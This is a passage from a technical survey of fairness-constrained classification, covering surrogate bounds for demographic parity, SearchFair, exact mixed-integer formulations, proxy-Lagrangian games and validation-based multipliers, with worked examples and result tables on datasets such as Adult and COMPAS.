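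Zhang and colleagues keep the problem convex by using one function to bound the difference from above and another to bound it from below. They first check whether a constraint is necessary at all. If 51% of men and 48% of women have high grades, and the classifier uses nothing but a high or low grade, no classifier can produce a difference of more than three points. Where larger differences are possible, one choice of bounds is

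upper: average over A of max(0, 1 + f) + average over B of max(0, 1 − f) − 1,
lower: average over A of min(1, f) + average over B of min(1, −f) − 1.

For the eight people, these bounds are +1 and −2, and the true difference of −0.50 lies between them. Zhang and colleagues derive limits on the two bounds that guarantee the true difference stays within a chosen tolerance. The guarantee is useful only if some classifier satisfies both limits, but the bounds are at least 2 apart for every classifier, much like the hinge bounds discussed earlier. On the toy data, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier satisfied the limits when both tolerances were 1.13 or less, or when the lower tolerance was zero and the upper was 1.95 or less. Since a difference in selection rates cannot exceed 1, no classifier could meet tolerances that restricted the difference in both directions.

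Bounded functions avoid the influence of extreme scores. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, use tanh(k·max(0, s)), which approaches the exact count as k grows. They keep k small because a large value makes the gradients less useful. Their function is flat for negative scores, so the fairness term has no gradient for people the model currently rejects.

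Khatti and colleagues measured how much the steepness of the curve matters. They set a minimum ratio between the two groups' selection rates and compared it with the ratio the trained model achieved. With an ordinary sigmoid, the achieved ratio was far below the minimum. When they multiplied scores by 50 before applying the sigmoid, the two ratios almost matched wherever the constraint was active. On Adult, a model constrained to a ratio of 0.8 reached that ratio with a training accuracy of 81.4%. Adding a second fairness constraint reduced accuracy to 75.7%, about the same as a classifier that gives everyone the same answer.

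### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues accept that a convex surrogate will be inaccurate and use the true count to decide how much weight it receives. Their method, SearchFair, trains a classifier to minimise

average loss + λR(f) + βΩ(f),

where R is a convex surrogate for the signed difference in selection rates, Ω is a penalty on complexity, and λ and β are weights. Without the fairness term, the classifier usually favours one group. With a large enough λ it favours the other. If the true difference changes continuously with λ, it must be zero somewhere in between. The search has four steps:

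1. Train with λ = 0 and count the selection rates. If the classifier favours A, use the upper bound of Zhang and colleagues as R. If it favours B, use the negative of the lower bound.
2. Train with λ = 1 and check that the classifier now favours the other group.
3. Train with λ halfway between the two values, count again, and keep the half of the interval in which the difference changes sign.
4. Repeat step 3, ten times in all, and return the fairer of the two classifiers at the ends of the remaining interval.

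Ten halvings determine λ to within about 0.001. R does not have to be accurate, as long as increasing its weight eventually reverses the direction of the difference.

The proof of continuity has two parts. The first shows that the classifier changes gradually with the weight λ. If the training objective is strongly convex with constant m, and R always lies between −B and B, then changing the weight from λ to λ′ moves the classifier by at most √(8B|λ − λ′|/m). A squared penalty on the parameters provides the strong convexity. The second part shows that a small change in the classifier causes only a small change in selection rates. This requires each person's score to vary continuously with the classifier and almost nobody to have a score of exactly zero. Otherwise, a tiny change could flip many decisions.

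The theorem covers the difference in the population, but in practice SearchFair counts people in a sample, so sampling error remains. The strong convexity condition also rules out ordinary neural networks. The table gives the difference in selection rates on test data, followed by the classification error, for five of the comparisons.

| Data and model | No constraint | Covariance constraint | SearchFair | Error of a constant answer |
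|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.25; 16% | 0.21; 16% | 0.02; 19% | 48% |
| Dutch census, RBF | 0.16; 19% | 0.13; 20% | 0.02; 23% | 48% |
| Adult, RBF | 0.21; 18% | 0.20; 18% | 0.01; 24% | 24% |
| Communities and Crime, RBF | 0.67; 14% | 0.45; 20% | 0.02; 32% | 34% |
| COMPAS, RBF | 0.20; 32% | 0.12; 35% | 0.07; 40% | 46% |

SearchFair came close to parity on the first four data sets, but its classifier remained clearly useful only on CelebA and the Dutch census. On Adult, it was no more accurate than giving everyone the same answer, which satisfies parity trivially. The SearchFair classifier on CelebA had a difference in average scores of 0.42, so a strict covariance constraint would have excluded it. On German Credit, with only 700 training cases, SearchFair brought no significant improvement. The two-player method of Cotter and colleagues, which enforces the true count through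 a game, performed about as well as SearchFair overall.

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) applies a continuity argument to the decision thresholds. It gives each group a threshold that varies continuously with a single parameter, and proves that exactly one value of the parameter satisfies demographic parity. Separate thresholds require knowing each person's group when the decision is made, which Zafar and colleagues set out to avoid.

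### Exact counts and new data

It is also possible to enforce the count without any surrogate. An exact formulation gives each person a variable vᵢ that must be 0 or 1, and ties it to the score with

−M(1 − vᵢ) ≤ f(xᵢ) ≤ Mvᵢ,

where M is larger than any score. A positive score forces vᵢ to be 1 and a negative score forces it to be 0, so the average of vᵢ in a group is its selection rate. A mixed-integer solver, which can handle variables restricted to whole numbers, then finds the most accurate classifier that satisfies the parity limit. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, show that dropping the whole-number requirement leads back to a limit on average scores. The covariance constraint is therefore a loose version of this exact problem.

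Exact formulations are slow but practical for small problems. Deza and colleagues solved one within a few minutes for 500 training cases from CelebA. When they constrained the whole distribution of predictions instead of a single threshold, they could usually handle no more than 100 cases. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) uses integer variables to limit unfairness across subgroups in classifiers built from logical rules.

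Exact counting eliminates surrogate mismatch but can increase the constraint generalisation error. Deza and colleagues found that models trained under the exact constraint tended to give several training cases scores very close to zero. The solver can count a score of exactly zero either way, because both values of vᵢ satisfy the inequalities. Slightly different inputs can flip the decisions on scores near zero, so a model that satisfies parity in training may violate it on new data. Suppose each group has 250 people, and parity in the training sample depends on 25 members of A who score just above zero. If half of the similar people in a new sample score just below zero, A's selection rate falls by five percentage points.

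The covariance constraint and the hinge bounds make this less likely. A score of 0.01 adds almost nothing to an average of raw scores, so a model cannot satisfy the covariance constraint by moving people just over the threshold. Deza and colleagues suggest that this is why loose surrogates sometimes perform better on new data than their mismatch would imply.

They propose limiting the difference between groups at several thresholds around zero, even though only the threshold at zero determines decisions. A cluster of A's members just above zero would then create a difference at the next threshold up. They tested up to 15 thresholds between −3 and 3 on CelebA, using a convex approximation of the exact problem. The exact single-threshold model had the best combination of accuracy and parity on the training data. On test data, the approximation with 15 thresholds did about as well or slightly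 better, and it reached levels of parity that the covariance and hinge constraints could not. This is weak evidence of a real advantage over the exact model, because the test set had only 500 people. With two equal groups and selection rates near 50%, the standard error of a measured difference would be about 4.5 percentage points.

Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern with a method that adjusts the surrogate during training. They multiply one group's surrogate by a factor, which they update to bring the surrogate difference closer to the true difference on the training sample. This made classifiers trained with raw scores or hinges fairer on test data. With sigmoids, for which the mismatch between the two differences was already small, it sometimes made classifiers slightly less fair. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the sample and the population, because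 reducing an already small mismatch can fit the selection rates of one particular sample.

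## The 80% rule: enforcing the true count while training on a smooth substitute

SearchFair uses the true count to choose a single weight, and it retrains the classifier for every weight it tries. The two-player method of Cotter and colleagues adjusts the weights within one training run and can handle many constraints. Their leading example is a version of the "80% rule":

minority members selected ≥ 0.8 × all people selected.

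They trace this rule to the Housing for Older Persons Act, a 1995 US law. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) quotes the better-known "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which instead requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and an employer selects 100 people, the count-based rule requires 80 of them to come from the minority, but the four-fifths rule requires only 17.

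In the standard form, the count version is 0.8 × (others selected) − 0.2 × (minority members selected) ≤ 0. Its hinge upper bound is

0.8 × sum over others of max(0, 1 + s) + 0.2 × sum over the minority of max(0, 1 − s) − 0.2 × size of the minority.

Suppose a sample of 500 people includes a minority of 100. A classifier selects 40 of the minority and 10 others, all with scores of +0.5. It gives the other 60 minority members −0.5 and everyone else −1. The classifier meets the 80% rule exactly, so the true constraint value is 0, but the hinge value is 12 + 22 − 20 = 14. A multiplier updated using the hinge value would keep rising even though the classifier already satisfies the rule.

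### Only one player needs a gradient

The player who sets the model's parameters θ needs a gradient, and therefore a surrogate. The player who sets the multipliers can use the original constraint, because the Lagrangian is linear in each multiplier. Its derivative with respect to a multiplier is the constraint's current value, which a program can find by counting.

Let g₀(θ) be the average loss on the training sample, gᵢ(θ) the true value of constraint i on that sample, and g̃ᵢ(θ) a smooth upper bound on gᵢ(θ). Cotter and colleagues give the two players different functions, which they call proxy-Lagrangians:

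θ-player minimises λ₀g₀(θ) + λ₁g̃₁(θ) + … + λₘg̃ₘ(θ),
λ-player maximises λ₁g₁(θ) + … + λₘgₘ(θ).

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so putting more weight on a constraint takes weight away from the objective. The weight on the objective, λ₀, adds nothing to the λ-player's payoff. The λ-player therefore moves weight to the objective when the model satisfies every constraint by a margin, and to violated constraints when there are any.

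In an ordinary Lagrangian game, whatever one player loses the other gains. This game is no longer zero-sum: in the example above, the θ-player sees a violation of 14 and the λ-player sees none. That makes the game harder to solve. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve alone, and no efficient method is known for finding one in general non-zero-sum games. Cotter and colleagues settle for a weaker equilibrium, which they reach as follows:

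1. Create a square table M with m + 1 rows and columns, one for the objective and one for each constraint. Set every entry to 1/(m + 1).
2. Find the weights λ that M leaves unchanged, so that Mλ = λ.
3. Compute the gradient of the θ-player's function on a small batch of data, and move θ one step downhill.
4. Count the true constraint values on the batch.
5. Multiply the entry in row i and column j by exp(ηgᵢλⱼ), where η is a step size and the objective's row uses zero in place of gᵢ. Rescale each column to add up to 1.
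6. Return to step 2, for T rounds in all, and save the models along the way.

With one constraint, a violation of 0.2 and η = 1, the first round raises the constraint's weight from 0.5 to 0.525.

### External regret and swap regret

The λ-player updates its weights through the table M to keep its swap regret low, which is a stricter requirement than the usual one of low external regret. External regret is how much more a player would have earned by sticking to the single best choice in every round. Swap regret also counts what the player would have gained from selective changes, such as moving weight to constraint 1 only in the rounds when it was on the objective.

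The difference matters because the method builds its final classifier by drawing one of the saved models at random, with probability proportional to λ₀ in the round that produced it.

| Round | All weight on | Value of constraint 1 | Value of constraint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objective | +0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Constraint 2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The λ-player gets a payoff of 0 in round 1 and 0.1 in round 2. No fixed choice would have given more than 0.1 in total, so the player's external regret is zero. But the final classifier is always the model from round 1, which violates constraint 1. The problem shows up in swap regret, because moving round 1's weight from the objective to constraint 1 would have added another 0.1. This cannot happen with only one constraint, and low external regret would then be enough.

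If no such swap would raise the λ-player's average reward by more than ε_λ, then the average of λ₀gᵢ over the rounds is at most ε_λ for every constraint. Dividing by the average of λ₀ bounds the final classifier's expected violation, which is the feasibility guarantee. The θ-player needs only low external regret, because the optimality guarantee compares its models with one fixed alternative.

### A guarantee measured against the surrogate

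Write λ̄₀ for the average weight on the objective, and ε_θ and ε_λ for the two players' average regrets. The theorem states that the final classifier satisfies, in expectation over the random draw,

g₀ ≤ lowest g₀ among models with every g̃ᵢ ≤ 0 + (ε_θ + ε_λ)/λ̄₀,
gᵢ ≤ ε_λ/λ̄₀ for every constraint i.

The second line concerns the true constraints on the training sample, so surrogate mismatch cannot cause a violation beyond the stated error. The first line compares the classifier only with models that satisfy the hinge constraints. If the best model under the true constraints has an error of 10% and the best under the hinge constraints has 15%, the theorem guarantees about 15%. Using the hinge for both players would give the same guarantee. Cotter and colleagues expect their method to do better in practice because more models satisfy the true constraints than the hinge constraints, and some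 of those additional models may be more accurate.

Both regrets shrink in proportion to 1/√T, but a small λ̄₀ magnifies them. If some model satisfies every surrogate with a margin γ, and the objective varies by at most B, then λ̄₀ is at least about γ/(γ + B). With γ = 0.1 and B = 1, the regrets may be magnified by a factor of about 11. Guaranteeing a violation below 0.01 for a single constraint with values between −1 and 1 would then take nearly seven million rounds, even if the θ-player found the best possible model in each round.

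The version that uses gradient steps also needs a convex objective and convex surrogates. For neural networks, the proof replaces the gradient step with an oracle, an idealised procedure that always finds a nearly optimal model. Cotter and colleagues use ordinary gradient descent anyway and acknowledge that doing so has no guarantee.

### Why the answer is a mixture, and how to shrink it

Suppose training can produce only two models. Model A has an error of 10% and a constraint value of +0.04, and model B has an error of 14% and a constraint value of −0.04. Model A minimizes the ordinary Lagrangian when the multiplier is below 0.5, and model B does when it is above 0.5. The multiplier rises while training returns A and falls while it returns B, so training never settles on either model. Using each model half the time gives an error of 12% and an average constraint value of zero, a combination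 that neither model achieves alone.

Neural networks can behave in much the same way. Cotter and colleagues plotted error and violations during training on COMPAS, and both oscillated. In a run that used hinges for both players, the last model had a training violation of 0.128, worse than the 0.115 of a network trained with no constraint.

A mixture of thousands of networks would be impractical, so Cotter and colleagues shrink it with a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. They measure the loss and the m true constraints for each of the T saved models, then choose the probabilities p₁, …, p_T that minimise the average loss while keeping the average value of each constraint at or below a small tolerance. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the set of allowed probabilities, where at least T conditions hold with equality. One is the requirement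 that the probabilities add up to 1, and at most m come from the constraints. The rest must be pₜ = 0, so at most m + 1 models remain. In an experiment with four constraints, the program reduced 100 models to three.

Even a mixture of three models makes random decisions, so two identical applicants can receive different answers. Cotter and colleagues concede that this may feel less fair even when the group statistics improve. A mixture also takes more memory than a single model and is harder to test and debug. The constraint holds only on average over the random choice of model, and in the two-model example, half of all decisions come from a model that breaks it.

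They therefore tried returning one saved model. They ranked the models by loss and by largest violation, then kept the model whose worse rank was best. On test data, this model was never worse than the shrunken mixture on both error and violation. Keeping the last model was riskier, and it did worse than the selected model on four of seven data sets.

### The zero-sum alternative

Agarwal and colleagues also treat constrained training as a game and return a random mixture, but both players use the same Lagrangian with the true counts. Their method doesn't need a gradient because it assumes access to a learner that solves weighted classification problems. This is enough because, for any fixed multipliers, the constraints only change the penalty for each decision.

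Suppose a constraint limits group A's selection rate minus group B's, its multiplier is 0.3, and the sample contains 500 people from each group. A wrong prediction adds 1/1,000 to the error rate, and selecting a member of A adds 0.3/500, or 0.6/1,000, to the penalty. For a member of A with a positive label, selection adds 0.6 thousandths to the error plus penalty and rejection adds 1, so the learner receives a positive example with weight 0.4. For a member of A with a negative label, selection adds 1.6 thousandths and rejection adds nothing, so the learner receives a negative example with weight 1.6. Once the multiplier exceeds 0.5, selecting a member of A always adds more than rejecting one, so the method relabels A's positive examples as negative.

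In each round, the method trains a classifier on the reweighted data, counts its violations and raises the multipliers of the violated constraints by an exponential rule. Because the Lagrangian is linear in the mixture's probabilities, the game has an equilibrium, and the average of the rounds approaches it. The theory assumes that the learner minimises a weighted count of errors exactly, which is hard for most model classes, so a practical learner such as logistic regression minimises a smooth loss instead. In practice, this method therefore also uses a surrogate for the model and true counts for the multipliers. It trains a complete classifier in every round, whereas the proxy-Lagrangian method takes one gradient step.

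To allow for sampling error, Agarwal and colleagues loosen the limit on the sample, whereas Tong and colleagues tighten it. Loosening the limit makes an unlucky sample less likely to rule out a classifier that is fair in the population, but it also allows a larger violation in the population.

*FIFA* (2022) points out that the mixture requires storing every intermediate model. For large models, it favors a second version of the method, which tries a grid of multiplier values and keeps one classifier. The grid grows quickly, since trying ten values for each of four multipliers takes 10,000 training runs. Researchers still build on the zero-sum game. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to several fairness definitions at once and to more than two classes, and *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) also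 uses it for multi-class problems.

### Hinges for both players or for one

Cotter and colleagues first tested the proxy-Lagrangian on the Adult dataset with linear models. They required recall for each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) to be at least 95% of overall recall. The table shows recall as a percentage of overall recall for the two groups that fell short without constraints. Both constrained methods used the linear program.

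| Method | Test error | Women, training | Women, test | Black people, training | Black people, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for both players | 15.5% | 104% | 106% | 105% | 111% |
| Hinge for the θ-player only | 14.2% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

Training with hinges for both players overshot the limit and lost accuracy. Training with true counts for the multipliers hit the limit exactly and matched the unconstrained error rate, but fell slightly below 95% on test data.

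The theorem explains little of this success. If the surrogate constraints are valid upper bounds, no model can satisfy them, as with the two-sided hinge limits discussed earlier. The bounds for men and women would both have to be zero or less, but their average, weighted by group size, is at least 0.9. The optimality guarantee therefore has no feasible model to compare with. Replacing every count with max(0, 1 + s) would avoid this problem, but the result would not be the upper bound that the theorem requires.

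In a larger study, Cotter and colleagues compared the methods on three public data sets and four from Google. Each entry below gives the test error, followed by the largest violation of any constraint in training and in testing. A negative number means that every constraint was met with some slack. The constrained results are for shrunken mixtures, and in the last column the λ-player minimises swap regret.

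| Data set | No constraint | Hinge for both players | Hinge for the θ-player only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.4%; 0.020 → 0.015 | 9.5%; 0 → −0.003 | 9.5%; 0 → 0.002 |
| Adult | 14.3%; 0.080 → 0.056 | 14.4%; 0 → 0.003 | 14.3%; 0.018 → 0.056 |
| COMPAS | 31.1%; 0.115 → 0.108 | 36.8%; 0 → 0.028 | 31.7%; 0 → 0.011 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 15.2%; 0.173 → 0.236 | 25.4%; 0 → 0.028 | 19.8%; 0 → 0.090 |
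| Map Intent | 31.0%; 0.019 → 0.032 | 31.2%; 0.018 → 0.031 | 30.0%; 0 → 0.018 |
| Filtering | 27.6%; 0.316 → 0.323 | 33.7%; 0 → −0.001 | 32.4%; 0 → 0.013 |

True counts helped most clearly on Map Intent, where the task is to decide whether a search query calls for a map. The new model had to be at least as accurate as the existing one in each of ten regions. Using hinges for both players achieved almost nothing, while using true counts lowered both the error and the violation. On most of the other data sets, one method had the lower error and the other had the smaller test violation. On the seventh data set, with a single accuracy constraint on 1,814 carefully labelled examples, both methods met the limit with similar errors.

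Cotter and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive on which method gives better solutions in practice. They still advise against using hinges for both players, because it is hardly simpler and generally gave worse test results. On the bank data, the last model from such a run assigned everyone to the more common class.

### The simpler version in use

Swap regret mattered less in these experiments than in the theory. A λ-player that minimised only external regret usually produced slightly smaller test violations and slightly higher errors. The exception was Map Intent, where minimising swap regret did better on both. Cotter and colleagues found no clear case for the added complexity of swap regret. They recommend either the full method or a simpler one that updates the model with hinges, updates ordinary multipliers with true counts, and keeps the best saved model.

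*Cooper* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) makes this recipe easy to use in PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks. It is modelled on a TensorFlow library by Cotter and colleagues that is no longer actively maintained. The user supplies two numbers for a constraint, a smooth "violation" for updating the model and a "strict violation" for updating the multiplier.

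The Cooper tutorial *Linear classification with rate constraints* applies this to 400 artificial points, requiring a linear classifier to label at least 70% of them blue. Without the constraint, the classifier labels 50% blue. Using a sigmoid surrogate for both the model and multiplier updates raises this to 66%, because the average predicted probability of blue reaches 70% before the share of points labeled blue does. Using the true count for the multiplier update raises it to 70%. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because the sigmoid is not an upper bound, the multiplier follows plain gradient ascent, and the program keeps the last model. All three percentages come from the training points.

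### Nineteen constraints on 11,560 pairs

Enforcing constraints with true counts removes the surrogate mismatch but not the constraint generalisation error. That error was largest on Business Entity Resolution, where the task is to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same business. Cotter and colleagues required at least 95% recall in each of 16 countries, on chains overall, and on other businesses overall. A nineteenth constraint required accuracy on other businesses to be within ten points of accuracy on chains. They trained a small neural network on 11,560 pairs, so some countries had very little data.

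Eight variants used true counts, combining two kinds of regret with four ways of choosing the final model. Their largest violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 in training and from 0.075 to 0.19 in testing. With hinges for both players, the largest test violation never exceeded 0.042, but test errors were 25% to 34%, compared with 17% to 21% for true counts.

Part of the increase is ordinary noise in the test set. If each of 18 groups had 100 positive test pairs and a true recall of exactly 95%, the lowest measured recall would typically be about 91%. But the hinge models did better on the same test set. The usual explanation, that the hinge overstates violations and so leaves a buffer, fits the hinge runs that met the training constraints with a margin, but not the shrunken mixtures. The linear program had used up the buffer in both mixtures, leaving a training violation of zero, yet the test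 violation was 0.028 with hinges and 0.090 with true counts. True counts may leave more cases just on the right side of the threshold, as Deza and colleagues found with exact constraints, but Cotter and colleagues did not test this.

The failure on Adult is weaker evidence. The constraint for Black people used 345 positive training examples and 179 positive test examples, so the standard error of the measured test recall could be as high as 3.7 percentage points. The test violation was 0.056, about one and a half times that. Violations grew by less than 0.02 between training and testing on the two largest data sets, Map Intent (420,000 training examples) and Filtering (about 1.3 million).

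Cotter and colleagues advise practitioners to expect overfitting and tighten the limits in advance, especially for small groups. They also warn against limits that scale with the overall rate. If each group's false-positive rate may be up to 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the limit by increasing false positives in every group. On Business Entity Resolution, tightening alone could not have closed the gap, because the shrunken mixture's worst violation grew by nine points and a 95% recall limit can be raised by only five. Their follow-up method instead gives the two players different data.

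## Separate data for the model and for its constraints

People who train models usually choose hyperparameters, such as the strength of a complexity penalty, on a validation set kept out of training, because the weakest penalty would nearly always look best on the training data. Cotter and colleagues' follow-up method treats Lagrange multipliers as hyperparameters. One player sets the model's parameters using a training set, and the other sets the multipliers using an independent validation set. If a model satisfies a constraint only by fitting noise in the training set, it violates the constraint on the validation set, and the multiplier keeps rising.

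### Four numbers learned from fresh data

The method generalises a two-step procedure for equalised odds, a criterion that requires the same true-positive and false-positive rates in each group. A lender that meets this criterion approves the same share of reliable borrowers among men as among women, and the same share of defaulters in both groups.

An older approach, by Hardt, Price and Srebro, trains a classifier without constraints and corrects it afterwards. The correction uses only the classifier's prediction and the person's group, and it flips some decisions at random. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show that this can fail badly. Suppose half of all applicants repay, group membership matches repayment 95% of the time, and another feature matches it 90% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses only the group and has an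 error of 5%. Because its prediction adds no information beyond the group, the correction can equalise the error rates across groups (equalised odds) only by ignoring the prediction and the group, which raises the error to 50%. A classifier based on the other feature would satisfy equalised odds with an error of 10%.

Woodworth and colleagues therefore apply the constraint twice:

1. On the first half of the data, find the most accurate classifier whose error rates differ between groups by less than a small tolerance.
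2. On the second half, choose four probabilities, one for each combination of prediction and group, that a person receives a positive final decision.

Suppose the first step gives both groups a false-positive rate of 20%, but a true-positive rate of 84% in group A and 80% in group B. The second step can leave B's predictions unchanged, keep 95% of A's positive predictions, and turn 1.25% of A's negative predictions into positive ones. A's true-positive rate becomes 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.0125 = 80%, and its false-positive rate stays at 20%. In general, removing a difference of α adds at most α to the error.

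Because the second half of the data determines only four numbers, the complexity of the classifier does not affect how well the constraint generalises. With n cases, of which a share P belongs to the rarest combination of group and outcome, the violation in the population is at most a constant times √(ln(1/δ)/(nP)), with probability at least 1 − δ. The first step alone cannot match this bound. Woodworth and colleagues construct a problem in which the violation after the first step is at least 3 ln((K − 1)/5)/(4nP) half the time, where K is the number of classifiers in the class. For a million classifiers and 200 cases in the rarest combination, this lower bound is 4.6 percentage points.

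Correcting a model trained without constraints may rarely fail in practice. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) evaluated thousands of models on tabular data. Correcting the most accurate model gave trade-offs between fairness and accuracy at least as good as those of every other method they could test.

Both kinds of correction work because setting a few numbers is enough to enforce equalised odds on almost any classifier. The 19 constraints in the Business Entity Resolution task have no such simple correction. Multipliers are a more general alternative, because any problem with m constraints needs only m multipliers.

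### Fixing the models before seeing the validation data

Cotter and colleagues keep the two players and the swap-regret updates of the proxy-Lagrangian method, but change the data that each player sees:

θ-player minimises λ₀ × (average loss on the training set) + Σᵢ λᵢ × (average of surrogate i on the training set),
λ-player maximises Σᵢ λᵢ × (average of true constraint i on the validation set).

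The surrogates are optional, and a differentiable constraint can serve both players unchanged.

The validation data still influence the model through the weights, so the models are not independent of the data that check them. Cotter and colleagues deal with this by restricting the weights to a finite grid:

1. Choose grid points so that every possible set of weights lies close to one of them.
2. Assign each grid point a model that nearly minimises the θ-player's function on the training set. An oracle finds this model and always returns the same one for the same weights.
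3. In each round, update the weights using the validation set, round them to the nearest grid point, and take that point's model.

The validation data determine which grid points the procedure visits, but they cannot change the model assigned to any point. The training set alone therefore determines every model the procedure could return, so the bound for a finite class applies, with the number of grid points in place of the number of models.

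The grid needs at most (10B̃/ε)ᵐ points, where ε is the accuracy of the optimisation and B̃ is the largest absolute value of any loss or surrogate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the validation set and the population is below

B √{[m ln(10B̃/ε) + ln(2m/δ)] / (2N)}

for every constraint and every model visited. N is the number of validation examples and B is the range of the constraint scores. Setting B and B̃ to 1, ε to 0.01 and δ to 5%, four constraints need a grid of up to a trillion points. The logarithm reduces that number to 27.6, so the bound remains useful.

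| Validation examples | One fixed model, 4 constraints | Two data sets, 4 constraints | Two data sets, 19 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.186 |
| 16,000 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 0.066 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the model. By contrast, the VC bound used earlier gives about 0.21 for a linear classifier on the 122 features of Adult, even with all 32,561 training examples. For a neural network with 50 hidden units and about 6,200 parameters, the VC bound exceeds 1 if the VC dimension is as large as the number of parameters.

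A range of 1 is right for a rate measured over everyone, but it makes the bound too small for constraints on small groups. Writing a group's rate as an average over the whole population requires dividing each member's score by the group's share. For a group that makes up 5% of the data, this raises the range to about 20 and the bound with 16,000 examples from 0.032 to 0.64. Applying the argument only to the group's 800 members gives a tighter bound of 0.14.

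The bound also becomes useless when there are very many constraints. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models with a separate multiplier for each training example. If there are as many constraints as validation examples, the bound exceeds 1 however large the sample is. The violations in that study still generalised well to new data, so a useless bound does not imply a large gap.

### Where model complexity returns

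The bound guarantees that violations in the population are close to those on the validation set. It does not guarantee that the violations on the validation set are small. For the final random mixture of models, the theorem limits each population violation to

ε/λ̄₀ + validation generalisation error,

where λ̄₀ is again the average weight on the objective.

As before, a small λ̄₀ magnifies the first term, and a model that satisfies the constraints with a margin γ prevents this. But γ must now exceed the optimisation errors plus the validation generalisation error plus twice the training generalisation error, which does depend on the model's complexity. If γ is 0.1 and the oracle is exact, then with four constraints and 16,000 validation examples the training generalisation error must be below 0.024, about a ninth of the VC bound for the linear classifier on Adult. The bound on the mixture's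 error also includes the training generalisation error. Instead of relying on this worst case, users can check λ̄₀ after training or count the violations on the validation set.

The theorem states the margin in terms of the true constraints, but its proof requires a model that satisfies the surrogates by that margin. With hinge surrogates, such a model may not exist, as with the recall constraints on Adult in the previous section.

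A second version of the method replaces the oracle with gradient descent. It requires the objective and the surrogates to be strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Small changes in the weights then cause only small changes in the best model, so every model the method visits lies near one of the grid models. The argument also requires the true constraints to change gradually with the parameters. Rate constraints depend on counts, which change in jumps, so this version's generalisation bound does not cover them.

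In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues used simpler algorithms without guarantees. These update the parameters and the weights together after each small batch, without a grid or an oracle. The current model depends on all earlier values of the weights, and through them on the validation data, so the set of possible models is no longer fixed in advance. Cotter and colleagues call the use of two data sets here a heuristic.

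### A recall constraint on artificial data

The first experiment used a problem designed to cause overfitting. Cotter and colleagues drew 1,000 points from two overlapping normal distributions in the plane and trained classifiers to tell which distribution each point came from, with recall of at least 97%. Each point's 1,000 features measured its closeness to 1,000 reference points as exp(−distance²/2σ²). When σ is small, only the nearest reference point matters, and a linear classifier behaves much like a rule that copies the nearest neighbour's label.

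The experiments used equal-sized training, validation and test sets, with results averaged over ten random splits. The comparison method gave both players the training and validation sets combined, so both methods used the same amount of data. Using separate data brought recall on the test set closer to the target but slightly lowered accuracy. The advantage was smallest for linear models and largest for neural networks with 100 hidden units.

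### Four real data sets

The second experiment used a linear model on Communities and Crime to predict which communities have high crime rates. The false-positive rate in each of eight groups of communities, defined by racial composition, could not exceed the overall rate. On Business Entity Resolution, the experiment used a lattice model, a kind of interpolated lookup table, with the same 19 constraints as before. It used neural networks with 50 hidden units on Adult and COMPAS, deliberately larger than the tasks needed. On COMPAS, no group's true-positive rate could exceed the overall rate by more than five points.

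For the proxy-Lagrangian version (Algorithm 3), the table gives the test error, then the largest constraint violation in training and in testing. With two data sets, the training violation comes from the validation half. Negative numbers again indicate slack.

| Data set | No constraint | One data set | Two data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 14.2%; 0.231 → 0.300 | 17.3%; 0 → 0.022 | 19.9%; 0 → −0.008 |
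| Business Entity Resolution | 15.6%; 0.309 → 0.278 | 22.2%; 0.026 → 0.073 | 22.1%; 0.040 → 0.072 |
| Adult | 15.6%; 0.077 → 0.075 | 15.6%; 0 → 0.011 | 16.9%; 0 → 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 35.3%; 0.004 → 0.046 | 35.3%; −0.005 → 0.038 | 37.8%; −0.003 → 0.004 |

The COMPAS results show most clearly why separate data can help. The unconstrained network almost satisfied the constraint on its training data, with a violation of 0.004, but its test violation was 0.046. When both players used the same data, the multiplier had almost nothing to correct, and the test violation fell only to 0.038. Measuring the constraint on the validation half revealed the violation, and training to correct it reduced the test violation to 0.004.

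On Business Entity Resolution, the violation rose by 0.047 from training to testing with one data set and by 0.032 with two. The test violation hardly changed, because the two-data-set model had a larger violation in training. Cotter and colleagues do not explain this result. One likely reason is that the lattice model overfitted little, with an unconstrained error of 14.8% in training and 15.6% in testing, so there was less overfitting to correct. The constraints were also hard to meet. A higher multiplier can only push the model to lower the constraint's surrogate on the training half, which may do little for a country with few training pairs.

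The figures are averages over 100 random splits of the training data, but the test set was the same each time. Averaging therefore reduces the variation due to the split but not the error due to the choice of test set. This matters most for Communities and Crime, which had only 499 test examples. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute violations, because all the methods were evaluated on the same test examples.

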